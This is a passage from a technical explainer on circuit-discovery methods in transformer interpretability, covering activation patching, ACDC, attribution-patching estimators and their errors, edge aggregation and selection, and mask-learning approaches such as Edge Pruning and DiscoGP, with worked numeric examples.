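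The results for B are the same. Noising one component at a time therefore misses inputs when either one is enough, and denoising one at a time misses inputs when both are needed. *PatchLens* (2026), an explanation of these methods for non-experts, states that if inserting a clean activation doesn't change the corrupted run's output, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. With AND, that conclusion would be wrong for both inputs.

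Running both tests is enough in this small case, but not in every case. Suppose C follows the majority of three inputs. C doesn't change if one input is corrupted in a clean run or restored in a corrupted run, because the other two still form a majority. Both tests therefore miss the effect of all three inputs, which appears only when two are patched at once. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out a related problem with testing whole sets of paths: any set that covers a majority of the inputs passes perfectly, even though the model uses them all.

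*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much patching one site at a time can miss, assuming that the effect of the patched sites is a cubic polynomial and the connection between them is linear plus a constant. Single patches cannot detect interactions between sites, which are the terms that multiply their variables together. These terms account for three of the ten coefficients with two sites (30%) and 71.4% of the coefficients with five. These are shares of all the terms a cubic can contain, and real models may use few of the interactions.

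Denoising can also restore the output without showing how the model computed it. A late component's clean activation already contains the results of all earlier steps, so patching that activation alone can restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that successful denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that all the relevant information passes through. To find the rest, an experimenter has to corrupt everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives.

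### ACDC: automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC. It works by noising, one edge at a time:

1. Choose the graph, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ. Start with every edge in the circuit H.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
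3. At each node, cut one incoming edge, so that the node receives the source's corrupted activation through it.
4. Measure how far the circuit's predictions are now from the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence D, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
5. If D has risen by less than τ, leave the edge cut for good. Otherwise put it back.
6. Continue until every edge has had its test. The edges that remain are the circuit.

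A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits the damage from each cut but not the total, so the effects of thousands of individually minor cuts can add up. If two edges can substitute for each other, the algorithm may cut the one it tests first and keep the other, so the order of the tests can affect the result.

The main drawback is that every edge needs its own test on all the prompts. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 100 prompts, that is over three million evaluations. Scoring every edge exactly takes two runs per edge per prompt pair, according to Méloux and colleagues, who did so only for GPT-2 small on one task. For larger models, most researchers estimate the scores from gradients. Researchers still use ACDC on small models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to extract 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to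 1.4 billion parameters.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's circuits with circuits people had found by hand. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small should continue with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges. All 68 were in the hand-built circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. In the IOI example they show, every head ACDC kept was also in Wang and colleagues' circuit. However, ACDC found the negative name movers only at very small thresholds. It missed them entirely when it used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, because cutting a harmful head improves the logit difference.

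A match between an ACDC circuit and a hand-built one is weak evidence that either is right. Conmy and colleagues think that the hand-built circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and miss important ones. For a better standard, they tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose weights encode a known program. ACDC did poorly when activations were replaced with corrupted ones but recovered both circuits perfectly when they were replaced with zeros, so corrupted activations can be the wrong choice even though they are generally recommended.

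### Backup heads and self-repair

The OR case occurs in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching in the ablated model and found that other heads were now raising the score of "Mary". They called eight of these heads "backup name movers". Of the two negative heads, one now lowered the score less than before and the other raised it.

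*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines one backup head, head 6 in layer 10. In the intact model, it gives 29% of its attention to the right name but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the name movers are ablated, it adds 0.21. Before ablation, one could therefore suspect the head's backup role from its attention but not from its small contribution.

McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour, which they named the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated the attention or MLP half of each layer in turn and measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the top answer changed. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together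 restored about 70% of the lost score.

Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the right answer's score. When the layer is ablated, a backup adds an extra 0.9 and the late MLPs subtract 0.5 less than before. The score then falls by only 0.6, so the layer seems less than a third as important as it is in the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that repair is usually incomplete, so an important component still has a visible effect. That didn't help much with the name movers, whose visible effect was only 5%.

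Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they found backups in a model trained without dropout. They suggest that training steps might occasionally break components accidentally and so favor redundancy, but they call this conjecture.

Path patching avoids part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the logits, they held all other heads at their original outputs, so no backup head could respond. This let them find the name movers even though ablating them had little effect. A component with a large direct effect and a small ablation effect probably has a backup, or its output is partly cancelled later.

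*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports repair in the Pythia, OPT and Llama model families. In Pythia-410M, the backup response grew as the experimenters removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from the text. When they instead left these heads in place and blocked only their direct input to the backup heads, the backup heads did not compensate. The signal that activates the backup heads must therefore take another route, which tests of direct connections alone would miss.

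## Estimating influence from gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run to measure the effect of each component or edge. Neel Nanda introduced attribution patching to estimate all of these effects at once. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output metric M would change if each entry of an activation changed slightly. A single backward pass, which works from the output back through the model, computes the gradient at every component.

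Suppose a component's activation is a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one. The first-order Taylor approximation treats M as a straight line between the two:

M(a) − M(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · ∇M

The left side is the effect that activation patching measures. The right side multiplies the change in each entry by the slope of M with respect to that entry, then adds up the results. If M is linear, the estimate is exact.

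If M is curved, the estimate depends on where the slope is measured. Suppose M(a) = a², with a equal to 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. The true effect is 1. The slope, 2a, rises from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 2 on the clean one, so the estimate can be anywhere from 0 to 2.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the corrupted end | 0 × 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at the clean end | 2 × 1 | 2 |
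| Gradient averaged along the way | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at the corrupted end, plus a correction for curvature | 0 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² | 1 |

Attribution patching normally uses the gradient at the clean end, so here its estimate would be twice the true effect. Most later methods are designed to get closer to the values in the last two rows without needing thousands of extra runs.

### One backward pass for all edges

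Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). Write z_u and z′_u for component u's output on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v M for the gradient at the input of a later component v. Then

score of edge u → v = (z_u − z′_u) · ∇_v M

All edges out of u share the same difference, and all edges into v share the same gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 sources and 445 inputs that read from them (three for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLPs, and one for the final output). Two forward passes give the differences and one backward pass gives the gradients. Each of the 32,491 edge scores is the product of one difference and one gradient. Syed and colleagues form a circuit from the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

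For 100 prompt pairs, EAP takes 200 forward and 100 backward passes instead of over three million runs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that EAP took 1.6 seconds on GPT-2 small with 100 examples on one GPU.

A gradient can be zero even though the effect is large, as at the corrupted end of the a² example. With EAP this happens whenever the metric is the KL divergence, which ACDC uses. EAP takes its gradient from the unmodified clean run, where the divergence from the full model is zero. This is the lowest value the divergence can have, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum, so every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using other metrics, such as the logit difference.

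### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each input word matters. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

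score of edge u → v = (z_u − z′_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇_v M(blend k), for k = 1 to m

Blend k is k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough in practice. In the a² example, with a rising evenly from 0 to 1, five blends give slopes of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, which average 1.2. More blends bring the average closer to the true change of 1. Blending also makes the KL divergence usable, because its gradient on a blended prompt isn't zero. The amount of computation rises about m-fold but still doesn't depend on the number of edges.

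Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG scores with real patching scores in GPT-2 small and found mixed results. On six tasks, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the patching scores, always higher than EAP's. However, EAP-IG's total error wasn't consistently smaller, and EAP ranked the full list of edges more accurately. EAP-IG did better mainly on the 50 or so most important edges, which matter most for a circuit, and its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. On subject–verb agreement, for example, EAP scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP too low, and the circuit failed without that edge.

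Another reason for the mismatch is that blending the prompts changes every component at once, while a patch changes only one. Suppose M = ab, where a and b are both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. As with the AND rule earlier, corrupting either one in the clean run lowers M by 1, while restoring either one in the corrupted run doesn't change M. EAP-IG gives each a score of ½, which is a sensible way to divide the credit but matches neither patching result.

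To estimate the effect of a real patch, one can instead move a single component's activation in small steps and leave the others alone. With enough steps, the average gradient gives the exact effect, but the steps must be repeated for each component. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 days of GPU time per task.

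### Weighting gradients by how far the activation moves

EAP-IG moves the input evenly, but an activation deep inside the model may respond unevenly. Let a = x², where x is the input and goes from 0 to 1. The metric is still a² and a still goes from 0 to 1, so the true effect is still 1. Averaging the gradients over even steps in x gives

1 × ∫₀¹ 2x² dx = 2/3

The estimate is too low because the first half of the steps in x covers only the first quarter of a's range, where the slope is small. Conductance corrects this by multiplying each gradient by the distance a moves during that step. Since a changes at a rate of 2x,

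∫₀¹ 2x² · 2x dx = 1

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, built a method called CEAP on this idea. They compute the sum

score = Σₖ (gradient at step k) × (a at step k+1 − a at step k)

which needs the same runs as EAP-IG. They prove that conductance has a property they call additive order preservation. It applies when the output is a sum of separate branches. If patching one branch changes the output more than patching another, conductance gives the first branch the larger score. The proof is short: adding up slope times movement along a branch gives exactly the change in that branch's output, which is what a patch of that branch measures.

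Integrated gradients can rank components in the wrong order. If the example gains a second branch, so that the output is a² + 0.8x, the first branch changes the output by 1 and the second by 0.8. EAP-IG scores them 2/3 and 0.8, which ranks the less important branch first, while conductance scores them 1 and 0.8. The theorem doesn't cover branches that multiply each other. For M = ab with a and b moving together, conductance also gives each component ½.

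Wu and colleagues tested whether the better weighting makes circuits more stable. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit from each set, and measured the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits. They did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, and tested each template separately because different templates gave different circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

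However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because both methods score edges as activations throughout the model shift from one prompt's values to the other's, while a test of the circuit freezes everything outside it at corrupted values. The activations in the test then follow a different path from the one the scores describe. Greater stability is useful for comparing circuits, but it doesn't make the scores predict more accurately what a circuit will do alone.

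### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps to two forward passes and one backward pass, but changes what the backward pass computes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Its rules treat some parts of a nonlinear step as constants:

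- RelP treats the factor by which layer normalisation rescales the stream vector as fixed.
- The activation function in many MLPs multiplies its input x by a number between 0 and 1 that itself depends on x. RelP treats this number as fixed too.
- Some newer MLPs multiply two signals together. RelP halves the gradient there, so that it doesn't count the product twice.

In the a² example, the output is a × a. RelP halves the clean gradient of 2, which gives a coefficient of 1 and an estimate of 1. This estimate is correct because a is 0 on the corrupted prompt. If a went from 0.5 to 1, the true effect would be 0.75. The clean gradient would overestimate it as 1 and RelP would underestimate it as 0.5, so both would be off by 0.25.

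Whether the rules help in real models therefore has to be tested. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. The table lists each method's correlation with real patching for five of the models, rounded to two decimals, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
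|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The difference was most striking for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching scores were essentially uncorrelated with the real effects (0.006) and RelP scores correlated strongly (0.956). In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP reached only 0.55 to 0.62. A high correlation doesn't mean that individual scores are right, since doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

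Rezaei Jafari and colleagues relay Nanda's explanation for why attribution patching did worst on the residual stream and the first MLP in GPT-2 small. Patching the residual stream replaces a large vector, and layer normalisation responds to the change in a strongly nonlinear way. The first MLP works as an extension of the embedding, and a linear approximation fits it poorly. A practical drawback of RelP is that someone has to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

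### Correcting for curvature

The fourth estimate in the a² table keeps the ordinary gradient and adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a change of δ in an activation,

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, and Zhang and Wang add the second. The Hessian is too large to write out, but the correction needs only its product with δ, which software can get by computing ∇M · δ and differentiating it again. On Pythia-410M, the corrected estimate took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang describe getting the corrections for all components from one such Hessian-vector product. However, if δ changes all the activations at once, that product also includes terms for pairs of components changing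 together, which don't belong in an estimate for a single component.

The correction is exact for a² but not for sharper curves. Suppose M = a³. At the corrupted end both the slope and the curvature are zero, so the corrected estimate is 0, although the true effect is 1. Splitting the change into K equal steps and correcting at each one reduces the error to 1/K², so two steps give 0.75 and five give 0.96. Zhang and Wang prove that the error in their multi-step version shrinks at this rate whenever the curvature changes smoothly.

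They tested the correction on GPT-2 small, two Pythia models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, which range from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For attention heads, a single correction cut the typical error by 72% to 90%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for instance, the median error fell from 5.4% to 0.5%. Results were less consistent for the most important heads. The next table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true scores.

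| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The single correction overshot on Pythia-410M and more than doubled the error. Errors of 40% or more remained on factual prompts even with five steps. The large reductions in typical error therefore come mostly from less important components.

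Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from nonlinearity downstream of the patched component. Node A from the earlier example shows how this can happen. The output was 3A − 2B, where B is the larger of 2A − 3 and 0, and taking A from 0 to 4 raised it by 2. At the clean end, where A is 4, the slope is 3 − 4 = −1, which gives an estimate of −4. At the corrupted end, where A is 0, B is inactive, so the slope is 3 and the estimate is 12. Both errors arise downstream of A, from the bend in B and the near cancellation of A's two routes to the output.

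Zhang and Wang report that János Kramár and colleagues identified both kinds of failure in 2024: a slope taken in the wrong region of a nonlinear function, and routes that cancel. Their method, AtP*, is a set of fixes aimed at both. Zhang and Wang re-implemented it from the published description and tested it on Pythia-410M's attention heads. AtP* cut the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the curvature correction cut it to 1.0%. The curvature correction wouldn't help with node A, because the slope changes abruptly at one point and is constant on either side, which makes the second derivative zero at both ends. Averaging the slope along the way does work. The slope is 3 for 1.5 units and −1 for 2.5 units, which adds up to 2.

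The downstream claim is hard to dispute for a head's output, since only the downstream network can respond to the patch. The evidence is less clear for neurons. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with that of the whole network, and found that the two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). But their local formula omits the downstream gradient, which the chain rule multiplies by the neuron's curvature. Their other measurements suggest that the activation function matters a great deal. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neurons patched just before that function and 4% for neurons patched just after it.

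Zhang and Wang also use curvature to predict which estimates will be wrong. Their reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

In the a² example, the gradient at the clean end gives an estimate of 2 and a correction of size 1, so R is 0.5. A value near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 had an R of 1.32 on the IOI task. It had the seventh-largest true effect of all 144 heads, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of more than four and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

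Across components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of R > 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. Most of the misclassified estimates were for components that barely change or barely matter. Among the other three quarters of components, R separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly. Computing R takes the same Hessian-vector product as the correction, so checking R before making a single correction saves no computation. R is more useful for choosing which components to give several steps or a real patch.

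### When to run the real patch

Estimating influence is of little use in a small graph, because measuring it directly takes few runs. For example, patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes only 144 runs per prompt.

Gradient scores are most reliable when the patch is small and the path to the output is close to linear. In Zhang and Wang's tests, median errors were 4% to 7% for attention heads and for neurons patched after their activation function, but 33% to 45% for the residual stream and for neurons patched before that function. These figures may not hold for other models, since attribution patching's correlation for attention outputs was 0.98 in GPT-2 small and 0.40 in Qwen2-7B. A researcher working on a new model or task should therefore actually patch a sample of components and compare the results with the gradient scores.

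The components with the highest scores also need to be actually patched before being included in a circuit, and this may be enough to find the top few. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) worked with MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer. When they used their whole patching budget on the neurons with the highest estimates, they recovered nearly all of the true top ten.

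Checking only the highest-scoring components misses important ones with low scores, such as the head ranked 27th, and gives little information about the errors in the rest of the list. Zhang and colleagues therefore use some of their patches on a sample of neurons with high, middle and low scores. Errors on a single prompt tend to be in the same direction, so they take the median error in the sample and shift the estimates for all unpatched neurons by that amount. With 256 real patches per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the highest-scoring neurons. In Qwen3-32B, the method lowered the error by 14% to 18% with about 1% of the neurons in each tested layer patched. The sample has to be representative, because the estimates got worse in eight of nine settings when they used the median error of the highest-scoring neurons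 instead.

A similar correction can carry over from one set of prompts to another, because the estimates for a given component are often wrong in the same way. On factual prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured the errors in some attention heads' estimated scores and used them to correct those heads' average scores on new prompts. This cut the error in the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On the IOI task, the same procedure raised the error by 52% in one of those models, so a correction learned on old prompts needs checking against a few real patches on the new ones.

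## Combining scores from many prompts into one graph

The methods described so far score each edge on each prompt, but most published circuits are meant to describe a whole task. Building such a circuit takes two steps. Aggregation combines each edge's scores across prompts into one number, and selection uses those numbers to choose the circuit's edges. Most researchers, including Wu and colleagues, average each edge's scores and keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero.

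### Averaging the scores

Other ways of aggregating can produce a different circuit from the same scores. Suppose a task has many prompts and we compare three edges:

| Edge | Scores | Mean | Median | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 on half the prompts, −2 on the rest | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 on all prompts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 8 on a tenth of the prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

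If the circuit has room for only one of edges A and B, ranking by the ordinary (signed) mean selects B, and ranking by the mean of absolute values selects A. If it has room for only one of all three edges, ranking by the signed mean selects C, by the median B, and by the mean of absolute values A.

The signed mean estimates how much the model's average result on the task would change without the edge. The absolute mean estimates the average size of the change in output per prompt, regardless of direction. The median is the middle score, so it doesn't reflect the large effect that an edge like C has on a few prompts.

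Edge A might carry a preference for the first name in the sentence. That helps when the right answer, "Mary", comes first ("When Mary and John …") and hurts when it comes second ("When John and Mary …"). An explanation of why the model is good at the task can omit A, but an explanation of its individual answers has to include it. The signed mean also depends on the mix of prompts. If "Mary" came first in three quarters of them, A's mean would be 1 and A would rank above B and C.

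A different weakness of the absolute mean is that errors don't cancel. If an edge has no effect but its gradient estimates are each off by 0.6, some too high and some too low, its absolute mean is 0.6 and it ranks above B.

Ranking edges by the absolute value of their average score differs from averaging the absolute values of their scores. A's average is zero, and so is its absolute value, so A still comes last. But this ranking does keep edges that consistently lower the right answer's score. Hanna and colleagues chose it for this reason, since heads like the negative name movers are part of how the model behaves.

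### Choosing edges that form a connected graph

The simplest selection rules keep every edge above a threshold or the k edges with the highest scores. Neither rule checks that the edges connect. Suppose a circuit may have two edges from this small graph:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Y → output | 0.7 |
| embedding → X | 0.6 |
| X → output | 0.5 |
| seven earlier components → Y | 0.1 each |

Keeping only the highest-scoring edges can produce a useless circuit, because some nodes may have no route to the output and others may have no input. Hanna and colleagues address the first problem with a greedy search that starts with only the output node. At each step, the search considers the edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit, adds the one with the highest absolute score, and adds that edge's source node too. Every node in the circuit therefore has a route to the output. Some may still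 lack an input, so a final step removes them.

In this example, the greedy search adds Y → output and then X → output. It considers embedding → X only after X has joined the circuit, and by then it has reached the two-edge limit. The final step then removes both edges because neither X nor Y has an input. The best choice is embedding → X → output, which the greedy search would have found with a limit of three edges.

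Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replace the greedy search with an integer program, which considers all the edges together. Let a(e) be the score of edge e, and let x(e) be 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. The program maximises

Σ a(e) · x(e)

under these conditions:

- The circuit has at most k edges and includes the input and the output.
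- An edge can be in the circuit only if the nodes at both ends are.
- Every node except the input has an incoming edge, and every node except the output has an outgoing one.

In early experiments, the integer program reached much higher total scores than the greedy search, but its circuits were not much better at reproducing the model's behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the edge scores are too inaccurate for a better search to help much. Adding the scores is also valid only if the effects of edges add up, which they often don't. Solving the program becomes much slower as the number of edges grows, so the researchers tested it only on models of up to about 2 billion parameters.

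Their other two changes concern the sign of the scores. They computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the data and found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on the IOI task were positive in some samples and negative in others. To filter out such edges, they draw ten new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and compute each edge's average score on each dataset. If these ten averages have mean μ and standard deviation σ, they calculate the interval

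μ ± 1.96 · σ/√10

and keep the edge only if the whole interval is on one side of a threshold.

This filter is more lenient than a 95% test should be, because σ already measures the uncertainty in the edge's average, and dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives an interval of 0.04 to 0.16, so the edge passes a threshold of zero. Without the division, the interval is −0.10 to 0.30 and the edge fails. The filter would also usually remove edge A from the first table, although A has a large effect on every prompt.

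The last change reserves a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges, because ranking by absolute value can let in too many negative ones. In a circuit of 100 edges with a share of 0.6, the 60 highest-scoring positive edges go in first, followed by the 40 largest remaining edges of either sign. The best share varies with the model and task, so researchers have to tune it for each. In the benchmark tests, combinations of these changes mostly beat the greedy search, but usually by small margins.

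### Learning which edges to keep

Instead of scoring edges one by one, Bhaskar and colleagues search for the whole circuit with gradient descent. Their method, Edge Pruning, leaves the model's weights alone and gives every edge from j to i an adjustable number z(j,i) between 0 and 1, called a mask. The mask blends the source's current output with its output on the corrupted prompt:

input to i = Σⱼ [z(j,i) · current output of j + (1 − z(j,i)) · corrupted output of j]

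A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 cuts it. Training adjusts all the masks together to minimise

loss = KL divergence from the full model + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Here s is the share of edges removed so far and t is the target share, which rises during training. The first term penalises a circuit whose predictions differ from the model's, and the other two push it towards the target size. Training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ so that the loss continues to favour removing edges.

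The final circuit requires masks of exactly 0 or 1, but gradient descent requires values that can change gradually. Bhaskar and colleagues add random noise to each mask, stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many masks are therefore exactly 0 or 1 even during training, and at the end they round the rest using a threshold such as 0.5. With edge masks alone, the method had trouble removing enough edges, so they also gave each node a mask, which can remove all of the node's outgoing edges at once.

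Since the masks train together, an edge's value depends on which other edges remain. This seems to help most when the prompts are varied. On IOI prompts from 30 templates, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. With 200 prompts, it took 46 minutes, while EAP took 21 seconds and ACDC took over five hours. With 100,000 prompts, it was faster than EAP because it trained for a fixed number of steps, and its KL divergence from the full model was 0.20, compared with 3.78 for EAP.

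Bhaskar and colleagues also used the method on CodeLlama-13B, with prompts about whether expressions like "(not False) and False" are true. With 32 H100 GPUs, they found a circuit containing 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges. The circuit answered 79% of the prompts correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

A small circuit that works may still leave out much of what the model uses. If two edges do the same job, the size penalty rewards cutting one of them. DiscoGP, from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, counters this with an extra loss term. DiscoGP learns masks for individual weights as well as edges, and replaces whatever it cuts with zero. The aim is a standalone circuit, one that can do the task with everything else switched off. The loss is

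L = L_fidelity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse

The three terms are:

- **Fidelity:** −Σ log p(ŷ), where ŷ is the full model's answer and p is the probability the circuit gives it.
- **Completeness:** −Σ (1/K) Σₖ log q(yₖ), where q(yₖ) is the probability that the rest of the model, without the circuit, gives to the kth of K possible answers. This is lowest when the rest of the model can only guess.
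- **Sparsity:** the average chance that a weight's mask is open, plus the same average for edges.

Suppose the possible answers are "Mary" and "John". If the rest of the model gives each name a probability of 50%, the completeness term is 0.69 for that prompt. If it still gives "Mary" 90%, the term rises to 1.20, which suggests that the circuit is incomplete.

On the IOI task, DiscoGP's circuit had 2.0% of GPT-2 small's edges and 1.8% of its weights, and its accuracy was 100%. The rest of the model had an accuracy of 49%, which is about chance. ACDC's circuit scored 52% in the same test, but the comparison is unfair to ACDC, which selects edges that work alongside corrupted activations instead of zeros.

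Yu and colleagues prefer zeros because corrupted activations can leak information about the task. In an earlier version of their paper, *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024), they found that the original activations and their replacements from other IOI prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. But we would expect sentences with nearly the same wording to have similar activations, and the similarity doesn't show that the replacements reveal the right name.

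Gradient scores can reduce the compute needed for mask learning. Arad and colleagues describe an entry to their shared task that initialized Edge Pruning's masks with EAP-IG scores. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses attribution patching to discard most of the graph before learning masks for the rest, and reports a 46% speed-up with no loss of faithfulness. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* learns masks for nodes of every size at once, from whole blocks to single neurons.

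All of these methods start again for each task. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train one policy to remove edges from GPT-2 small. After training on twelve tasks, the policy found circuits for seven new tasks without further training, including a 628-edge circuit for choosing "he" or "she". However, its circuits were larger and took more computation to find than those from a separate search for each task.

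### Different templates, different circuits

Researchers who use a single circuit for a task assume that the model handles all of the task's prompts in roughly the same way. Wu and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. They identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Circuits also varied by template on the IOI and greater-than tasks and in Pythia-160M. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* likewise reports that IOI circuits cluster by prompt structure.

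Averaging over both groups would produce a graph that describes neither and is risky to act on. When Wu and colleagues took a circuit they had used to encourage plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, it encouraged singular verbs instead.

Training a model so that most of its weights are zero shrinks its circuits, which might force it to use one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested this on small coding models with tasks such as matching single or double quotation marks. The models still used different circuits for different templates. These circuits overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks, so the sparser models may just have been reusing the same components for more tasks.

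Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because a task can have endlessly many templates. That doesn't quite follow from their results, since many templates might share a few circuits, as they did within the two groups. But nobody has a reliable way to predict which circuit a new template will use.

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows that good test results can hide such a mixture. The researchers found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B from three sets of prompts: addition problems, prompts that list which object is in which box and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box D contains the", and an even mixture of the two. Each circuit had 5% of the model's edges. In the table, a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every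 edge corrupted.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. It appears to contain both circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the box circuit, and 2% were in neither. A researcher who thought the mixed dataset was one task would have no reason to suspect that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

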